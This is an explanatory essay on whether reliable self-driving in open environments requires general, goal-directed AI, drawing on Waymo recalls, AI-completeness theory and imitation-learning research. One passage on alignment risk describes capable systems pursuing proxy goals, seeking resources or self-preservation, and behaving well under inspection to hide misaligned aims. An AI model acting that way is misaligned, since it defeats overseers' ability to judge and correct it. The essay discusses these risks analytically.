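# Does reliable competence in open environments require general, goal-directed AI?

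## What the question asks

Some jobs have a single, simple purpose but take place in a world that nobody can fully describe in advance. Driving is the standard example. AI safety researchers disagree about what a machine needs in order to do such a job very reliably. Some think a specialised system can do it with enough training and sensible safeguards. Others think that new situations will always keep arising, and that only something close to general intelligence (the ability to learn and perform well across most kinds of cognitive task) can handle them. They also think such a machine brings risks that a program built only for driving does not.

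A driverless car reaches a junction where the light is green but a police officer stands in the road with a raised palm. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21462* (2020) requires drivers to obey a traffic signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer". This rule is easier to state than to apply, because the car has to tell an officer from a pedestrian in a yellow jacket, and a signal meant for it from one meant for the next lane. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer. Something like the first case has happened. The robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and the officer then became temporarily obstructed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving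 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An easier version of the problem appeared years earlier in a Waymo video, described by Salon (2019), in which a car stops at a dead traffic light and waits for an officer's signal. That case is easier because the car has only the officer to follow, whereas at a green light it must also ignore a signal that is nearly always right.

### The terms

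Driving passengers is a *narrow task*, a job with one fixed kind of purpose, however varied the situations that arise. The street is an *open environment*, a setting whose possible situations nobody can list or sample in advance. The board game Go, by contrast, has far too many positions to write out, but a few rules generate all of them, and a program can practise on as many as needed. No such rules generate the things people do in roads. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as goal-directed computation in an "incompletely specified environment that includes humans". Every agent, on this definition, works in an open environment, but the definition doesn't settle the disputed question of whether everything that works in an open environment is an agent.

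*Reliability* means how rarely a system fails per unit of use, say per million miles, including in situations it has not met before. That last condition matters most because of the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are ten thousand kinds of oddity, and each turns up once in a hundred million miles. A car will then meet one every ten thousand miles on average, and it will usually be of a kind the car has never seen. Engineers call a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use *distribution shift*. For example, green meant go in nearly all the driving a car has learned from, but it doesn't at the junction with the officer.

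*World model* is a slippery term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds researchers using it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and more. The argument about reliability turns on a fairly strict sense: information inside a system that suffices to predict how its environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give this a mathematical form. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s. A world model is any estimate P̂ of these probabilities with a bounded error:

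|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

The condition is empty when ε = 1, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the interesting cases have a small ε. At the junction, s might be "green light, palm raised, car ten metres back", and a might be "brake" or "drive on". A car with a world model carries information about what is likely to follow from each action, such as that driving on may put it in the path of the cross traffic the officer has just released. The definition doesn't require a separate module for this information, which may be spread across the same network that steers the car.

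A system is *goal-directed*, or agentic, if it chooses actions for their predicted effect on an outcome and changes them when the predicted effect changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition, roughly that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes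 to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows of the change and now chooses left is goal-directed in this sense.

Under this test, Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would carry on as before if the room's heater were swapped for a cooler. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently. They treat most systems produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) the same way, because the training process adapts to what actions achieve, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. Much driving software might therefore come from a goal-directed process without being goal-directed itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes the thermostat, and requires more than adaptation. An agent must select, sequence and revise its behaviour in relation to some aim,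 and the word "planning" adds the sequencing.

Some people doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property of a system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formal measure of it, while *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it cannot be measured objectively from a system's behaviour or internal states. Even if the sceptics are right, an engineer can tell a car that the road is icy and see whether it brakes earlier for the officer. That test may be enough for most questions about the consequences of goal-directedness in a car.

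### One purpose, much knowledge

"Narrow" can describe what a system is for or what it knows, and the two often differ. A task can have a narrow purpose but require broad knowledge. A taxi driver has one purpose, but may need to know that brown water can hide a missing piece of road, that a parade ends and is worth waiting for, and that firefighters may be depending on a hose lying across the street. These facts aren't about driving, and nobody could list in advance all the others a driver might need.

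In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. An agent with high goal complexity breaks a goal into many subgoals, then balances and sequences them. Driving passengers across town plausibly requires this, because the driver has to handle merges, cyclists, blocked lanes and the passengers' impatience, even though the whole trip serves one purpose. Knowledge is not one of the four dimensions, and it needs separate treatment.

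Competence also requires acting appropriately on what has been recognised. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road-safety regulator, describes an empty robotaxi that came upon a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be impassable, but drove on at reduced speed. Similarly, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm. The fault is more ambiguous in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which reports that Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The remedy for failing to recognise a construction zone is more knowledge.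 Wrong priorities are a fault in how the system weighs one outcome against another, and a car could have them even if it recognised the zone.

### Four claims

Arguments that lead from driverless cars to dangerous general AI usually pass through four claims, often without pausing between them:

1. Reliability in an open environment requires broad knowledge.
2. Reliability in an open environment requires a world model.
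3. Reliability in an open environment requires goal-directed planning.
4. A system with broad knowledge, a world model and goal-directed planning is dangerous.

Someone who accepts the three requirements in a strong form comes close to calling driving "AI-complete", the label for tasks thought to be as hard as building general intelligence. But each claim could be true while the next is false.

Suppose a car has a catalogue of fifty thousand objects and events, each paired with a fixed response. It stops for a fire hose, and it stops for an officer's raised palm whatever the light. For anything not in the catalogue, it uses a *fallback*, a safe default such as pulling over or asking a person. If that car turned out to be reliable enough, and nothing with a smaller catalogue did, reliability would require broad knowledge but no world model, since the car predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues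 prove a result that points the same way: no procedure can recover a world model with a non-trivial error bound from a system whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, even if the system is perfect at those goals. But a catalogue might not cover everything that happens on a street, because hoses, officers and parades turn up in combination. Zhu thinks that effective decisions often require a system to capture the relevant dynamics at least implicitly.

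Prediction does not require goals. A mathematical model of the atmosphere can forecast rain without having any goal. A simple automatic emergency brake, an example closer to driving, predicts where the car and an obstacle will be in the next second or two and brakes if their paths cross. It doesn't compare braking with swerving, and it would keep sending the brake signal even if a mechanic wired that signal to the accelerator. But a system that chooses actions for their predicted effects must predict those effects, so anyone who accepts the claim about planning has already accepted a world model of some sort, though perhaps a small one.

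Familiar systems can also plan without being dangerous, because danger depends on what a system can affect as well as how well it plans. A satellite-navigation app searches for the quickest route and replans when a road closes, so it adapts its choices to their consequences, but it can only draw a line on a map. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include what an agent can affect in their efficacy rating, which runs from E.0 to E.5. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulated world scores E.3, the same as an agent with only a constrained set of actions in the physical world.

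The claim about danger concerns *alignment risk*, the risk that a capable system pursues something its makers did not intend, rather than the harm a two-tonne car can do without having any goals. Training can reward only what designers manage to measure, and a system may learn to pursue a stand-in that matched the intended goal in training but departs from it later. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu, 2024) treats coherent, goal-directed behaviour as a key prerequisite for this problem. Kenton and colleagues are concerned that such behaviour can become pathological in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and that it may include seeking resources or self-preservation, which help with almost any goal. Broad knowledge makes a wrong goal more harmful because it supplies more means. A robotaxi that aimed only to keep journeys short could take unsafe shortcuts if it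 knew only lanes and speeds, but it would have more ways to pursue that goal if it also understood dispatchers, software updates and regulators. Long-range planning adds to the harm because it makes steps with no immediate benefit worth taking, such as behaving well under inspection. For that reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, though it also calls the evidence of deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal.

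### Why the answer matters

If narrow systems suffice, society could automate driving and much other work without building a general agent. Eric Drexler's proposal of comprehensive AI services, in which many bounded services together provide general capability and no single agent is in charge, depends on a similar assumption. If narrow systems do not suffice, developers could build general agents without intending to. They would add knowledge to handle floods, prediction to handle officers, and planning to handle blocked roads, each time for a good safety reason. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* observes that making systems more agentic is a natural way to make them more useful, and that some prominent researchers have called for explicitly non-agentic designs instead.

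Developers can also make a system more reliable by restricting the environment it operates in. An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. After the flood, Waymo restricted its cars when and where high-speed roads were more likely to flood. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company withdrew freeway trips nationwide in November 2026, after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways. Keeping a car off freeways prevents it from entering a closed freeway lane and requires no additional intelligence. But it also makes the car less useful as a taxi, and a competitor whose cars can handle freeways will not have to accept that limit.

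## 1960–2012: tasks said to need the whole of intelligence

Machine translation was an early example of a narrow task suspected of requiring broad knowledge. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that no foreseeable program could, without human help, translate as well as a qualified person. His main evidence was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have separate words for the two. The story doesn't mention sizes, but readers choose the enclosure without thinking because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen.

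Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that enough of the surrounding words make a word's meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. A program with a list of related words would find "inkstand" near "pen" and choose the meaning "writing tool", which is right for "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen". His colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd because people work out facts as they need them, and there is no end to the facts they can work out. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

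Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might not contain one. But as long as some occur, a translation service that promises human quality needs a person to correct its output. He also warned against judging progress by the easy part of the work. Suppose the words of a Russian sentence allow tens of thousands of English versions, and a program settles all but four words, each with three possible renderings. Only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain, so the job looks nearly done. He called this impression an instance of the "80% fallacy", since the last fifth would take many times the effort of the rest and a few per cent would stay out of reach.

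### Brittle experts

By the 1980s many of the most impressive AI programs were expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge of one field, often as hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, complained that they were "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In its intended use it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But it had information about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, and none about illness or death. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient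 would probably die first of untreated diarrhoea.

MYCIN handled another gap better. Medicine came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when a user typed in a bacterium missing from its knowledge base, it returned "unrecognized response", a crude but safe fallback. The cholera case was more dangerous because the bacterium was in the knowledge base, so the program gave no warning that its advice left out something vital. A narrow system can hand difficult cases to a person only if it can detect which cases are difficult, and that may take knowledge from outside its field. McCarthy was unsure how far this applied to MYCIN. A physician would presumably notice the missing treatment, but McCarthy allowed that some common sense might be necessary "even in this narrow domain".

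A year later Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to build something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. They observed that people fall back on more general knowledge, and draw analogies with distant subjects, when their specialist knowledge fails. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of a disease as an invading army and try to contain it. Cyc would therefore hold both encyclopedic facts and the common sense that encyclopedias omit because every reader has it, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. If Lenat and colleagues were right, an expert system fails in its own field partly because it lacks knowledge of other fields.

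### "AI-complete"

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for such tasks in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used it in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, where he suggested that solving any one AI problem would lead to solutions to all the others, and John Mallery applied it to foreign policy in 1988. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, makes the more cautious claim that solving such a problem presupposes human-level AI. Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. The 1991 edition noted that all attempts so far had failed, and a later edition repeated this for 1993. In *AI-Complete*, a glossary entry for AI alignment researchers, Alex_Altair and Costanza R make the stronger claim that solving such a problem is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence.

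The arguments for calling a task AI-complete were often quick. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes several from Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia article. Shapiro argued that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. But a system could know everything in an encyclopedia and still be bad at planning or at learning a new skill. Shapiro also wrote that vision may require general intelligence if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough. That is hard to deny, but only because "interpreting" can cover almost any kind of thinking.

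### Two attempts at a definition

The "complete" in "AI-complete" comes from complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A problem C is NP-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. C is itself in NP.
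2. A polynomial-time procedure, called a *reduction*, can turn any other problem in NP into C.

A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) credits NP-completeness with showing that thousands of seemingly unrelated problems, from physics to industrial planning, are the same in this respect. It also warns that a reduction powerful enough to solve the original problem by itself can ignore C, in which case every problem in the class counts as complete. A meaningful reduction must therefore be too weak to solve the problems it converts.

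Nobody had a class of "AI problems" as well defined as NP, so both attempts at a formal theory used people to define one. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) added a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine does ordinary computing and can ask the person questions. The person acts as an *oracle*, a component that answers certain kinds of question in a single step. Yampolskiy describes more realistic versions, in which the person takes longer to read longer questions, answers correctly only with some probability, or works better when rewarded. A task's difficulty is then measured by two quantities, the person's work and the machine's work.

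The University of Illinois describes the aim of Amir's project as a theory that relates fundamental AI problems to one another. Suppose a person composes a reply to each of n sentences in a written conversation. If the person remembers what came before, the machine only has to pass on each new sentence, and the person's work and the machine's work both grow in proportion to n. If the person forgets everything between replies, the machine must resend the whole history each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences, or 210 for a conversation of twenty. The measure is useful for driving because it comes in degrees. A car that needs a person's help once a week and one that needs it at every junction both fall short of full automation, but the first needs far less help.

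Yampolskiy offered an all-or-nothing definition of AI-completeness in 2012. He imagined a function called HumanBest, which takes any string of text and can do whatever any human mind could do with it. An AI problem is one that this function can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine in writing and tries to tell it from a person. Any AI problem can be converted into a Turing test by asking it as a question and taking the machine's reply as the solution. A similar step converts the Turing test into question answering, and text-to-speech software converts question answering into speech understanding.

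The first step has a gap, because a machine can pass the Turing test by resembling one person, while HumanBest has the abilities of everyone who ever lived. If the judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, the machine can reply that it doesn't know, as most people would, and still pass. The conversion works only if the machine always gives the best answer any human could give, and requiring that comes close to assuming the conclusion.

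The definition excludes some tasks. Yampolskiy notes that chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position can encode only a limited amount of information. Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions, so one position carries about 150 bits, or nineteen characters of ordinary computer text, which is too short for most questions.

### A question on a road sign

Roads do not have this limit, because people can write on them. Suppose a sign at a fork tells drivers to keep left if the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen, and otherwise to keep right. A driver who obeys it correctly has solved Bar-Hillel's problem. The trick works in general:

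1. Take any yes-or-no question that a person could answer and print it on the sign, with "left" for yes and "right" for no.
2. Send the driver down the road and see which way it turns. The turn gives one bit of information, which is the answer.
3. For a longer answer, build a row of forks. The first sign asks whether the first bit of the answer is 1, the second sign asks about the second bit, and so on. An answer of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, takes 800 forks.

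Printing the signs takes polynomial time, since each sign is about as long as the question and the number of signs depends only on the length of the answer. The printer doesn't need to know the answer, because driving correctly here means obeying the sign, so the reduction doesn't answer the question itself. Any driver that handles every possible road correctly can therefore answer every question that people can answer, which makes driving AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definition.

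People have made this argument as a joke. When *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022) raised the question on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Viliam imagined a barrier with two gates appearing in front of a speeding car, each gate labelled with one side of a moral dilemma. Another commenter, ChristianKl, wrote that a car only needs to make the kinds of decision that humans make in a few seconds, which rules out signs with difficult theorems on them. But a quick decision can still draw on wide knowledge, as ChristianKl's own example shows. A woman who grew up in Karachi had told him that drivers waiting at a red light on a quiet road there move off if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a robber.

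Even if we accept the reduction, it shows only what a perfect driver can do, not that the driver wants anything or plans ahead. A program that converted each sign into the correct turn would need enormous knowledge, but it might do nothing except answer questions. The reduction therefore supports at most the claim that reliability requires broad knowledge, not the claims about planning and danger.

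### Worst cases and real roads

The reduction also depends heavily on the words "every possible road". Completeness concerns the worst case, so a driver who fails at one bizarre kind of sign has not solved the problem. Reliability depends on how often each case occurs. Let p(s) be the number of times a car meets situation s per mile, and let f(s) be the probability that it fails there. Its overall failure rate is

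F = Σ p(s) · f(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. If question signs turn up once in ten billion miles and the car gets every one wrong, they add one failure per ten billion miles. Nobody would keep a car off the road for that.

In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues had already built frequency into a definition that Yampolskiy quotes. It describes an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and the correct answers. A program solves the problem if, within a time limit, it answers instances drawn from the distribution correctly with at least a chosen probability. This definition is much closer to what a passenger cares about, but it requires someone to specify the distribution, and nobody can do that for a street. The same difficulty undermines arguments that learning human-level behaviour is computationally intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic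 Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) objects that one such proof treats the distribution of human situations as arbitrary, although the real one has a particular structure. A valid proof would need a rigorous mathematical definition of that distribution. Without one, theory can't show whether ordinary driving is within reach.

The worst-case objection deals with the question sign but not with the long tail of rare events, which can still make F too high. Much depends on how common these events are, and people can make them common on purpose. kraemahz lists attacks such as boxing a car in, throwing paint at its sensors, or posing as a road worker to rob it, and Viliam suggests blocking the road with cardboard figures that the car would take for people. Once criminals learn which situation defeats a car, it no longer matters how rare that situation used to be. A third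 commenter, quanticle, doubts that human drivers handle such attacks especially well, and asks what readers would do if someone stood in front of their car. That is a fair reply if the aim is to match human drivers.

A car can also stop at the sign and ask a person what it means. The formal definitions give no credit for this, but the only harm is a delay for the passenger. In Shahaf and Amir's terms, the person's share of the work is small but not zero, so the system still includes general intelligence, which a human supplies for a few minutes at a time. This works only if the car can detect when a problem is beyond its abilities, as MYCIN did with an unknown bacterium but not with cholera. It also works only where stopping is safe, which rules out the fast lane of a freeway.

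### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had a more radical reason to doubt that competence requires a great store of knowledge. In a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation", he argued that competent behaviour can arise without an internal model of the world. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review that borrows his title, quotes his complaint about "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Many researchers hoped that solutions to the subproblems would one day fit together, but Brooks thought that nobody understood human intelligence well enough to divide it into the right parts. Amir, who had a similar worry about solving parts of AI in isolation, responded with a theory of how the parts relate. Brooks instead built complete robots, starting with very simple ones.

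One of these robots had three layers of control. The lowest made it move away from nearby objects, the next made it wander in a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third made it look for distant places and head towards them. The robot had no central map or list of objects. It sensed what was in front of it, so if someone moved a chair, it had no stored position to update. On this view, a detailed internal model makes a system brittle, because anything the system assumes about the world can turn out to be false.

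Homes are open environments, and the early Roomba vacuum cleaners, made by a company Brooks co-founded, cleaned millions of them with simple reactions and no map. Brooks's approach suits tasks where a robot can sense what it needs to know from its surroundings and where mistakes do little harm. A Roomba can find a table leg by bumping into it, but driving into floodwater to find out whether the road has washed away is dangerous. Brooks also aimed his criticism mainly at explicit, central models, so it applies less strongly to a neural network that holds predictive information implicitly.

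### What happened to the hard problems

Some researchers once thought that chess might need the whole of intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a narrow system that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Its win is strong evidence against trusting intuitions about which tasks need general intelligence, but weak evidence about whether driving does, because driving takes place in an open environment and chess, like Go, does not.

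Narrow programs also solved CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles, often images of distorted words, designed so that most people can pass them and current programs can't. Von Ahn and his supervisor, Manuel Blum, published some as a challenge to AI researchers, and *Up to the Challenge* reports that Blum hoped to prove theorems reducing them to hard AI problems. Jitendra Malik and his student Greg Mori, at Berkeley, then wrote a program that cracked Gimpy, the CAPTCHA that Yahoo was using for registration. The program needed no knowledge of the world beyond what distorted words look like. Von Ahn's definition had allowed for this, since it counts a problem as hard only as long as no existing program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be hard to find.

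The breakthrough in object recognition came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs to choose among a thousand categories. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for about 15 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within three years, other networks had lower error rates than researchers had estimated for a person on the same test. These systems were also narrow, though they learned from a very large sample. They succeeded on the version of the task for which people could collect and label enough examples, but they did not solve the problem in the Jargon File, which was to see as well as a human. A network that labels a photograph "traffic light" has not understood that the officer below the light wants the driver to stop.

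Hector Levesque designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, to resist that kind of success. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about councils and demonstrators. Other pairs depend on other everyday facts. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance until 2018, when one scored 57.1 per cent on 285 examples, and a version of the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1 per cent a year later. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues attribute the scores above 90 per cent to large language models that had broad pre-training and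 were then fine-tuned on problems of this kind.

So broad training succeeded here, with some narrow training on top. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* cautions that the test, like the Turing test before it, had weaknesses that a system could exploit without human-level intelligence, so a high score proves less than Levesque had hoped. The result is still evidence that broad knowledge helps with such tasks. It is also evidence against the claim that they require an agent, because RoBERTa learned by filling in missing words in a large body of text, and on this test it only chose between two readings of a sentence.

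Machine translation advanced in two stages. In the 2010s, neural networks trained almost entirely on sentences paired with their translations became good enough for millions of people to use every day. These narrow systems did well because most sentences, unlike the one about the pen, can be translated without knowledge of the world. In 2020, He and colleagues tested translation systems on sentences that require common sense and concluded that this ability was still in its infancy. Language models, which are trained on text about nearly everything, have since learned to translate many of those sentences. Their success with the pen sentence is poor evidence of this, because it is famous enough to appear often in their training text, but they also handle new examples of the same kind. Bar-Hillel was right that the hard sentences depend on knowledge of the world, but he wrongly thought that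 no machine could acquire it, perhaps because he assumed that someone would have to write it all down.

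## 1989–2019: learned driving and the problem of rare events

Engineers who wanted a machine to drive, like the builders of translation programs, could either write down the necessary knowledge or have the machine learn it from examples. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network that learned from examples. It took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. After training on simulated pictures of roads, it could follow real ones, under certain conditions, in a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported that the network could learn a new kind of road in under five minutes from a person's driving.

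Engineers now call this approach *end-to-end driving* because they train one system as a whole, from sensor input to a steering command or a planned path. It developed slowly. According to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), an off-road robot of the mid-2000s called DAVE learned from hours of human driving but crashed about every 20 metres in complex terrain. That paper introduced DAVE-2, a successor for public roads built by the chip maker NVIDIA. Its designers wanted to avoid choosing features such as lane markings and guard rails by hand and then writing rules about them. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) notes that there is no hard boundary between the part of the network that processes images and the part that controls steering. In test drives, NVIDIA counted each human intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving.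 By that measure, the car was autonomous for 98 per cent of a typical drive in New Jersey, which is equivalent to one intervention every five minutes. The measure excluded lane changes and turns, which the person handled.

Most of the famous early cars were modular instead. A modular car uses separate software to detect and label objects, predict where each will go, and plan a path between them. Teams built such cars for the races that DARPA, the American military research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. In the first race, no car got further than about seven miles into a desert course of about 140 miles. Three years later, six cars finished a course through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 gave them ten 100-mile routes to complete, which their cars did. In 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else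 on board.

The prediction software in a modular car contains a small, explicit world model, and the car's planner chooses paths by their predicted results. ALVINN had no such model or planner. So by 2007 engineers had built driving systems with modest prediction and planning and very little general knowledge, and nobody had reason to fear the goals those systems might pursue.

### Copying a good driver

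ALVINN and DAVE-2 learned by imitation, predicting what a human driver did from what the driver saw. Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* why this is harder than it looks. Most machine learning assumes that the cases a system meets in use come from the same source as its training cases. A photo-labelling network can rely on this, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next. But a car's steering determines what its camera sees next. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the left of where a person would have driven, it sees the road from a position that hardly appears in the recordings. Its next command is then likely to be a little worse, which may take it further off course.

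Suppose a trip lasts T steps, and at each step the car has a probability ε of making a mistake while it is still where a human would have put it. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too.

1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε.
2. A first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1 wrong steps, counting itself.
3. Adding up over every possible t gives at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 wrong steps.

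The total number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the trip length. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in ten thousand wrong. Over one minute, or 600 steps, the bound is about 18 wrong steps, and over two minutes it is about 72. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected numbers of wrong steps would be 0.06 and 0.12.

A car that has learned to steer back after drifting will do much better than this worst case. Human drivers rarely drift, so their driving provides few examples of recovery, and engineers have to supply them. ALVINN's training included shifted copies of each camera image, and NVIDIA's included simulated views from off-centre and badly angled positions. In both cases, each added image was paired with a correcting steering command.

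*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a more general remedy, DAgger. The half-trained system drives, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and engineers add those situations to the training data and train it again. The system thus learns from situations that its own driving produces. After enough rounds, and under suitable conditions, its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T². The paper tested this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A system that learned only from human laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were all much alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after about fifteen rounds. Using DAgger on real streets is riskier because it requires letting a half-trained car make mistakes there.

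Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, found a way to produce the mistakes artificially. In *ChauffeurNet*, they began with plain imitation and found that "30 million examples are still not enough", although this was about sixty days of continuous driving and separate software handled perception and carried out the steering. They then altered the recordings so that the car appeared to have been knocked off its path, and generated a route back. In training, they also penalised the network for collisions and other undesirable events and encouraged it to make progress. The improved network handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

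Collision penalties make the training account for consequences, but the finished network still only turns a scene into a path, so it need not be goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' test. Engineers can alter recordings to create any number of examples of a car slightly out of position, because they know the car should steer back, but they can add a case like the police officer at the green light only if they have already thought of it.

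### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can also match a human's actions by relying on features that accompany those actions but don't influence them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as *causal confusion*. Such a network scores well on recorded data but performs poorly when it takes control.

The standard illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019). A camera inside the car records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light matches braking almost perfectly, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. More recordings of the same kind would only reinforce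 the mistake.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately reproduced this problem in Atari games and simple control tasks. They trained one imitator on the normal state of the game and another on the same state plus the player's previous action. The second imitator had more information and predicted the expert's recorded moves at least as well, but it played worse. Their remedy was to train a network that could act on any subset of the observed factors, then use a limited number of trial games or questions to the expert to find the right subset. Twenty factors have about a million subsets (2²⁰), too many to test one by one. They had validated the remedy only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed a narrower problem, in which a system learns to repeat its previous action. Because the misleading factor is known in advance,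 the method can work from recordings alone.

Driving has its own version, the *inertia problem*. A car waiting thirty seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, produces 300 steps. The rule "stay stopped if you are stopped" is right for 299 of them. A network that receives its own speed as an input can therefore predict 99.7 per cent of the steps correctly and still never move off. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls this family of failures "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. So far, each instance has needed either its own fix or DAgger, which requires laborious questioning of an expert. Some researchers dispute the causal diagnosis and instead blame distribution shift caused by the system's own actions, the problem Ross and Bagnell analysed.

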